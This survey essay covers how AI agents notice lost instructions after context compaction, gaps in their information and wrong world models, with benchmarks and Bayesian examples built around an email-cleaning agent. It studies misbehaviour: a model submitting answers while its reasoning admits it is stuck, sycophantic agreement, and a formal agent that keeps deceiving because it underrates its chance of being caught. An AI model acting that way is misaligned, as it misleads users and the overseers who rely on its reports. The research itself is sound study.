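A scaffold that still has the original history can test the agent directly. Before compaction, it saves 20 questions and their answers outside the context, and afterwards it asks the agent the questions. Suppose the developer accepts a loss of 5% of the facts. If the agent retains 95% and the questions are independent, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one question but only a 1.6% chance of failing four or more. Four failures are therefore good evidence that the summary has lost more than 5% of the facts.

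A good result is less informative, because an agent whose true retention is only 80% will still fail fewer than four questions 41% of the time. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A scaffold that applies this test after each of 30 compactions has a 38% chance of at least one alarm even if retention is 95% every time. The scaffold can reduce false alarms by asking a second set of questions before it acts on a failure.

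Choosing the questions is the harder problem. If the history contains 200 facts and one of them is the order to wait, 20 random questions have a 10% chance of including it. If the scaffold could identify the order as something to ask about, it could have pinned it instead. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) objects more generally that questions drawn from the old context treat all its facts as equally important, although a fact's importance depends on what the agent does next.

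Simple recall questions are also a poor test for overload when the context's only problem is its length. Du and colleagues found models that recited a problem perfectly from a long input and then failed to solve it. Similarly, a model may correctly answer "What must happen before you delete anything?" and still break the rule. A trial deletion in a copy of the inbox would test whether the model follows it.

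### Comparing a summary with the agent's next steps

Slipstream gets its test questions from the agent's own work. When the context reaches the limit, a model starts writing a summary, but the agent keeps working from the original context in the meantime. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has usually taken two to four more steps without having seen it. A judge, which is another model call, then checks two things:

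- whether the summary preserves the facts and constraints used in those steps
- whether it supports the same plan

If the judge scores the summary at least 7 out of 10, the agent continues from the summary plus the new steps. Otherwise, the scaffold first uses the judge's diagnosis to repair the summary. In one example, an agent had to find a first name shared by two people and had three candidates, Tom, Declan and Brian. The summary omitted Tom, the right answer. An agent working from that summary would investigate Declan next and see nothing wrong in its context. An agent still working from the original context would continue with Tom, so the judge could see the omission.

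Compared with ordinary compaction, Slipstream raised success rates by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points on software repair and by 1.3 to 4.6 on web research. It also saved time because the agent no longer had to wait for summaries. Letting the agent continue without a judge checking the summaries saved most of that time but did not improve accuracy, so the accuracy gain came from the judge. With a 9-billion-parameter agent, judges of only 2 and 3 billion parameters kept most of that gain.

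Chen, Pan and colleagues tested only two fairly small models, and the software agents compacted their context at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, far below the usual thresholds. The method also relies on errors appearing soon. In their traces, 88% of the compaction errors in software repair first affected the agent's behaviour within three steps, as did all of those in web research. But an instruction to wait may not matter for hours. If the agent spends its next three steps sorting newsletters into folders, it won't use the instruction, and nothing will prompt the judge to look for it in the summary.

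### Whether the context is enough for an answer

An agent could also check whether its context contains enough information to answer a question before answering it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so an agent could use it while working. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly in 93% of 115 difficult examples that people had labelled.

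Models that could make this judgement when asked often didn't act on it when answering. Adding retrieved text made them decline to answer less often. In one test, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without retrieved text but only 18.6% with it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 84.1% to 52%. Some of that drop is desirable, since the text often contained the answer. But when it didn't, the models still gave many wrong answers instead of declining.

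Models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions for which the context was insufficient, often from what they had learned in training, so refusing all such questions would be too strict. Joren and colleagues decided when a model should answer by combining its confidence with a judgement of whether the context was sufficient. This increased the share of correct answers among those given by up to 10%, although it did not help Gemma 27B on one dataset. These are 2024 models, so the rates may differ for newer ones.

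The definition works for questions where missing information is easy to notice. If the owner asks what the plumber charged and the context contains no bill, a judge can see that something is missing. But if she asks the agent to tidy the inbox, a context full of old newsletters looks sufficient, even if she once told the agent to wait and that instruction is missing from the context.

### Noticing a gap and acting on it

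*HiL-Bench* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice missing information while they work and ask for it. It added three to five gaps, such as a missing value, an ambiguous request or two contradictory requirements, to each of 300 programming and database tasks. An agent could question a simulated person, who answered only questions that addressed one of the gaps. Most gaps became visible only as the agent explored. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the written task but no access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

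With all the information supplied, four models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, they solved 4% to 24%. The table shows how they did on the two kinds of task:

| Model | Database: gaps found | Database: tasks solved | Programming: gaps found | Programming: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 5.3% | 23.5% | 2.0% |
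| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 17.3% | 27.0% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.3% | 36.2% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 39.3% | 34.6% | 9.4% |

The fall is so large partly because an agent that misses one gap fails the whole task. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it has a 14% chance of finding all four in one attempt and a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Trinh and colleagues also discarded tasks that agents could often solve without asking. The scores therefore don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary work, but they show that current agents overlook many gaps even when help is available.

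An agent can notice a gap and still fail to act on it. Trinh and colleagues classified failures on the database tasks and found that the GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without detecting any problem, while Claude Opus 4.6 often did detect one. In 45% of its failures to follow the task's requirements, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A scaffold that monitors the reasoning could intercept some of these submissions, but only when the model writes down its doubts.

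They then trained Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. The model gained 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward based on the share of gaps it had found. Even without the final reward, a question was worth asking if it had more than a 25% chance of addressing a gap, since 0.25 × 0.3 equals 0.75 × 0.1. A developer who considers interruptions more disruptive would need a larger penalty.

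After training on 120 tasks of one kind, the model found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more of the 30 tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks also improved performance on programming tasks, and vice versa, though by less. This suggests that part of the skill is general. But every gap in the test involved information that the task visibly required, and the training did not include rules that had dropped out of the context with nothing to prompt a question about them.

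### Who should do the checking

The case for leaving detection to the model is that only the model can interpret the content of its work. It can distinguish productive repetition from a loop, and when given written criteria, it compacted its context at better moments than a fixed threshold would have. It can also detect an ambiguous request that no developer foresaw. Its judgement improves with training, whereas a developer has to write and maintain each outside check.

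The argument for outside checks is that an overloaded model has to use its context to judge that same context. The Pokémon critic shows that adding a second model doesn't solve this if it reads the same text. The small judges in Slipstream were useful because they could see what an agent with the original history did next. A checker's access to information the agent has lost seems to matter more than its ability, which favours outside checks for catching losses during compaction. Training the model is more promising for ambiguous requests and missing values, where the evidence is in the agent's context.

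Neither approach has to depend on the agent being unsure. The scaffold can automatically search the original history for restrictions before each batch of deletions, so deleting 5,000 emails in batches of 100 takes only 50 searches. The developer has to decide in advance which actions trigger a search, but doesn't have to predict which instruction a summary will omit.

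## Whether an agent can tell that its model of the world is inadequate

An agent can search its saved history to recover an instruction that a summary dropped, but not a concept it never had. For instance, the email agent that records only sender, age and topic cannot represent a court order. More experience doesn't necessarily reveal this kind of misspecification, because in ordinary learning the agent only chooses among the descriptions it already has.

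### How an agent becomes sure of a wrong model

Under Bayes' rule, an agent multiplies the probability of each model by the probability that the model gave to the latest observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The rescaling hides poor predictions. If one model gave an observation a chance of one in a million and the only other model gave it one in a billion, the ratio of the first model's probability to the second's rises by a factor of 1,000, although both predicted the observation badly. As Albrecht and Stone (2018) point out in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey of how agents predict one another's behaviour, such probabilities only compare models with each other. A model can therefore have a probability of 1 and still be almost arbitrarily wrong.

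*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proved that, under certain conditions, an agent's beliefs end up confined to a particular set of models, even if none of them is true. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) showed that, for very large model classes, beliefs concentrate around the models closest to the truth as measured by KL divergence, of which there may be only one. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gave conditions under which beliefs concentrate on a single point, without assuming that the model is correct.

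Suppose an agent can represent only coins that land heads with some fixed probability, independently on each flip. It starts with every probability equally likely, then sees heads and tails alternate, a pattern that an agent could predict by remembering only the previous flip. After 20 flips, its estimate of the probability of heads is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.10. After 10,000 flips, the standard deviation is 0.005, so the agent is practically certain that the coin is fair. Half the flips are heads, and its average surprise, measured by log loss, is one bit per flip, both as it expects from a fair coin.

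Berk gave an example in which an agent's beliefs never converge, and a simple case shows how this can happen. An agent considers only two possible coins, one with a 30% chance of heads and the other with a 70% chance, but the real coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% coin by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. After 10,000 flips, it is ordinary for heads or tails to lead by 100, which puts the odds at about 10³⁷ to 1 in favour of the corresponding coin. Eventually the lead switches, and the agent becomes almost certain of the other wrong coin.

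These examples violate the assumption of realizability, which is that the agent gives its actual environment at least some probability from the start. *Embedded World-Models*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that without this assumption, the agent's loss is still bounded relative to that of each of its hypotheses. If the agent initially gives a hypothesis the probability π, its total loss exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most log₂(1/π) bits. For a hypothesis that starts at one in 1,000, this is about 10 bits, however long the agent runs. The coin agent has this guarantee, but it is of little use because the best fixed coin also loses a bit on every flip.

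Demski and Garrabrant list problems that an inadequate model can cause besides poor predictions. The agent's beliefs may oscillate forever, its stated probabilities may not match real frequencies, and it may misjudge hidden quantities or what causes what. They also argue that an agent can't start with a complete enough set of models, because it is part of the world it describes. A full model of the world would have to contain a full model of the agent, which would be as large as the agent. A model can also change what it describes. In their example, someone maps the route of an unfinished road, and the builders read the map and build the road somewhere else.

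### Testing a model from outside

The coin agent could discover its mistake by counting runs, which are unbroken stretches of heads or tails. In a random sequence with *a* heads and *b* tails, the expected number of runs is:

1 + 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

A random ordering of ten heads and ten tails has an average of 11 runs (unbroken stretches of the same result), with a standard deviation of about 2.2. A sequence that alternates between heads and tails has 20 runs, about 4 standard deviations above the average. Only two of the 184,756 possible orderings have that many.

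The test depends on the order of the flips, which the agent's model ignores. The agent needs only the number of heads and the number of tails to estimate the chance of heads, but if it saves memory by keeping nothing else, it discards the evidence against its own model. It therefore needs extra memory to detect that the model is inadequate. Here it needs only a little more, to store the previous flip and the number of runs so far. But if the coin instead lands heads twice, tails twice and so on, 20 flips contain 10 runs, almost exactly the expected number. The agent would have to remember the last two flips to notice that pattern, and longer patterns take more memory.

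The runs test is a predictive check, in which an agent works out what some feature of its observations should look like if its model is right, then compares this with what it has seen. For example, an email agent might predict that its owner will restore 1% of the emails it deletes. Out of 1,000 deletions, she should restore about 10, with a standard deviation of about 3. If she restores 30, the prediction is almost certainly wrong. Albrecht and Stone describe agents that similarly check their models of other agents by comparing the actions they predicted with those agents' recent actions. An agent that keeps rejecting its model can switch to another way of learning, or to a cautious default policy.

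A predictive check tests only the feature it measures, and it doesn't explain why a model failed. Adding more checks helps, but an agent that runs 1,000 checks, each with a 1% false alarm rate, should expect about ten false alarms. If the big world hypothesis is right, every model an agent can hold is wrong somewhere, so with enough data the agent could reject them all. Albrecht and Stone suggest that correctness may be too strict a standard, and that an agent should perhaps ask whether its model is good enough for its task.

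Change detection compares an agent's recent errors with its earlier ones. One common method keeps a running score:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + error − allowance)

Suppose an email agent normally sorts 5% of emails wrongly, each error counts as 1, and the allowance is 0.15. The score usually stays near zero, because it falls by an average of 0.10 per email whenever it is above zero. If the owner changes jobs and the error rate rises to 25%, the score rises by an average of 0.10 per email, and an alarm set at 5 goes off after about 50 emails. But if the error rate rises only to 12%, the score still tends to fall, and the agent may not notice for a very long time. Change detection can't reveal a model that was equally wrong from the start. It also wouldn't help the coin agent if a fair coin began to alternate, since the agent would lose one bit per flip both before and after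 the change.

An agent can also reserve some probability for all its hypotheses being wrong. The economists Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine. In their theory, a person assigns a probability to such a discovery and a value to the unknown consequences, even though these may not exist.

Holding back some belief can make an agent more careful, but that belief is hard to update from evidence. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, Bayes' rule requires every hypothesis to give a probability to each observation, and "none of the above" doesn't give any. If the designer specifies those probabilities, the agent can detect patterns that they make likely. Suppose the coin agent had put 99% of its belief on a fair coin and 1% on the idea that each flip depends on the last, treating every probability of a switch as equally likely. After 20 alternating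 flips, the odds would be about 265 to 1 in favour of dependence. But dependence is an ordinary hypothesis that someone had to think of in advance.

A fixed reserve also doesn't show which actions are risky, and even extreme pessimism, as discussed above, can't make up for a missing model. In the email example, asking was worthwhile when the chance of error exceeded 2%. If an agent always reserves 5% for the possibility that it has missed something, and deletion would be wrong in half of those cases, the reserve alone adds a 2.5% chance of error to every email, so the agent has to ask about all 5,000.

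### When the agent's own actions hide the error

These checks rely on the agent seeing evidence that its model is wrong, but its own choices may keep it from seeing any. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu et al., 2026) applies Berk–Nash rationalizability, an idea from economics. An agent settles on the model that best fits the results of its own actions, then chooses the best action according to that model. If that action produces evidence that supports the same model, the agent can keep using a wrong model indefinitely.

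Their main example is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are mistaken. The agent can either agree or give an honest correction. It assumes that if agreement wins approval with probability θ, honesty must win it with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent a world in which people usually approve of both. If it agrees a share *s* of the time, and the true approval rates are *p* for agreement and *h* for honesty, the best-fitting value is:

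θ = *sp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *h*)

Suppose users approve of agreement 60% of the time and honesty 80% of the time, but the agent models these rates as θ and 1 − θ. An agent that always agrees settles on θ = 0.6 and concludes that honesty would win approval only 40% of the time, so it keeps agreeing. A predictive check finds nothing wrong, because the agent expects 60% approval for its answers and gets it. An agent that is always honest settles on θ = 0.2 and stays honest. With a correctly specified model, the agent would choose honesty, which has the higher approval rate.

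Occasional experiments may not be enough to correct the agent's belief. If it gives honest answers 10% of the time, θ falls only to 0.56, and agreement still looks better. It would have to be honest more than 25% of the time before honesty looked better. But checking each action separately would reveal the problem much sooner. Over 100 honest answers, the agent would expect about 44 approvals and get about 80, 7 standard deviations too many.

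If users approve of each action less than half the time, the agent never settles. With approval rates of 20% for agreement and 40% for honesty, for example, whichever action the agent has been taking looks worse than the alternative, so it switches back and forth. In this model, honesty is the only behaviour that can last if users approve of it more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time.

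Xu and colleagues also consider an agent that can't represent a high enough risk of getting caught. Suppose successful deception is worth 10, honesty 8 and getting caught 0, so deception has the higher expected value only if the chance of getting caught is below 20%. The true chance is 30%, but the agent can't represent anything above 10%. It settles on 10% no matter how often it gets caught, and continues to deceive. A predictive check would expose this error, since the agent would expect 10 failures in 100 attempts and see about 30.

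They conclude that safety depends on the beliefs an agent can hold rather than on the size of rewards and penalties. Their formula doesn't fully support this. If the penalty for getting caught were 20 instead of zero, deception would be worthwhile only when the risk of getting caught was below about 7%, so an agent that believed the risk was 10% would stop. They also report that the behaviour of six families of language models matches their predictions. This makes the theory more plausible, but it doesn't establish that the models hold such simple beliefs, because other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour.

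### Whether language-model agents notice a change

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice when a rule they have learned stops being true. In each of 256 episodes, an agent handles a series of cases from a field such as finance or healthcare and chooses one of four actions for each. A hidden rule determines the best action from some of the case's details. The agent can learn the rule by making up cases, called probes, and seeing how well each action would do. Partway through the episode, without notice, one of the relevant details stops mattering and another takes its place, while a third starts to have the opposite effect.

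The researchers asked each agent to describe the rule just before the change and again at the end. In 36.3% of eligible episodes, the two descriptions were identical. The share was 65.6% for GPT-6 Luna and 54.2% for Qwen3.8-27B. The table shows results for five of the eight models, with accuracy on a scale where random choices score 0% and perfect ones 100%:

| Model | Accuracy | Different probes per episode | Score for identifying what changed |
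|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 88 | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 113 | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 42 | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 23 | 10.0% |

The agents could see how well their choices had done, so they had evidence that something was wrong. Among the six models that had learned something useful before the change, accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points in the next batch of cases. In the last two batches, all six were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

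Requiring a minimum number of probes raised the average from 34 to 54 per episode, but accuracy fell by 2 points. Accuracy rose by 9.4 points when agents could keep the cases they had already handled in their context, which the scaffold normally removed. The most informative probes may be repeats of old ones, since a different result for the same case is direct evidence of a change. For a given model, agents that repeated more of their earlier probes tended to identify the change better, although the correlation was moderate (0.37).

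Agents were also better at noticing that a different detail now mattered than that a familiar one now meant the opposite. They caught only the first change in 17.7% of episodes and only the second in 4.1%. An email agent might similarly learn that a new colleague's messages matter but fail to learn that its owner now wants to keep travel offers instead of deleting them.

This benchmark is easier in one respect than a world with a missing concept, because the agents could have described the new rule correctly if they had found it. Wang, Lai and colleagues told the agents which details each case contained and described the four kinds of rule in advance, and when the rule changed, it stayed the same kind.

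### Adding a concept that was missing

An agent that discovers something its model left out needs to revise its beliefs. Bayes' rule can't do this alone, because it never gives probability to something that started with none. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a theory of "growing awareness", in which the set of possibilities expands. An example in their 2010 working paper is Columbus, who presumably considered that he might reach India, turn back or sink, but could not have considered discovering a new continent.

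People can also know of an action and an outcome without knowing that one can cause the other. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the disease but had not imagined that the bowls could help spread it.

In this theory, an agent that discovers a new possibility reduces the probabilities of the old ones by the same factor, so their relative odds stay the same. Suppose an email agent thinks a message has a 60% chance of being a newsletter, a 30% chance of being personal and a 10% chance of being a bill. It then learns that some messages are evidence in a court case. If it gives this new category a 5% chance, the others fall to 57%, 28.5% and 9.5%, which keeps their ratio at 6 to 3 to 1.

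The theory doesn't determine the 5%. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) shows that the agent can work out all its revised beliefs from the probabilities of the newly discovered results if the outcomes of different actions are independent. Often they aren't. For example, two ways of catching the same virus both become more likely when more people carry it. Keeping the old odds can also be a mistake. If most of the messages under the court order had looked like bills, the agent should take most of the 5% from bills. The theory also starts from the moment of discovery, so it doesn't explain how an agent would make a discovery.

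A new model can also leave an agent's goal undefined. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things and states an agent uses to describe the world. His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, so it has to work out what its goal now means.

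De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one so that the two models' predictions match as closely as possible. In his test, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four squares, then learns that there are five. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. A search program matched the two ends correctly, so the translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end. It matched the new middle square to each of the two old inner squares with a probability of about one half. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the translated goal would have given full value to the fourth of the five squares and about half to the middle one.

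De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. He also considers defining the goal by what the agent senses, which would avoid the crisis because its senses stay the same. He rejects this because designers care about the world, and the agent might learn to manipulate the sensory signals that stand in for it. Demski and Garrabrant observe that people can keep their values when their theory of physics changes, because those values concern things like tables and chairs, not particles. A change in everyday concepts would be harder to adapt to. An email agent with the goal of deleting old newsletters may have no way to decide whether to delete one that it learns is evidence.

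### Telling noise from a missing concept

An agent shouldn't revise its model after every error, because some errors are noise. Alspector (2021), in *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, gives the example of a telescope pointed where a model predicts a planet will be. If the light is centred somewhere else, the model needs to change. If it is centred correctly but more spread out than expected, the telescope needs a better focus or lens.

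This check works when a missing concept shifts the average, but it misses the alternating coin, which has the average and spread expected of a fair coin. More generally, the agent can look for anything in its records that predicts its errors. Suppose an email agent deletes 1,000 messages, 50 of which mention a certain building firm, and the owner restores 30 of the 1,000. If the restorations had nothing to do with the firm, only one or two of the restored messages should mention it. If 24 do, the agent can tell that it has probably missed something, even if it has no concept of a court order. It should then test the pattern on new emails, because a search through thousands of words will find some that fit the old errors by chance.

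The agent can do this only if it has kept the original text. If it has reduced every email to a sender, an age and a topic, the name of the firm is gone and the errors look random. This is a reason to keep raw records, even when the current model doesn't use them.

Some errors come from too little calculation rather than a missing concept. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent could know the true laws of its world and still be unable to work out their consequences. An agent can test for this by spending more time on some of the cases it got wrong. If its predictions improve, too little calculation was at least part of the problem. If they don't, the cause could be a missing concept, noise, or a calculation the agent still can't complete.

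In other cases, the agent can't tell a pattern it has missed from chance. If a coin repeats the same irregular sequence of 1,000 flips, an agent with no other clue has to store a long stretch of flips and watch for more than 1,000 before it can see any repetition. With less memory, it may never distinguish the sequence from chance. More memory wouldn't help if the relevant fact never reaches the agent. If the court order arrived on paper and nothing in the emails shows which ones it covers, the owner's choice of which emails to restore will look random to any agent that sees only the inbox, though the agent could still ask her why she restored them.

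Errors that produce no feedback are the hardest to detect. Albrecht and Stone warn that an agent may use inadequate models of others "without ever realising it", and current methods generally don't let it determine whether its set of models is sufficient. For example, if an email agent wrongly deletes messages and its owner never looks in the bin, the agent will record no errors. Every check based on recorded errors will then pass until someone, such as a court, asks for the missing messages.
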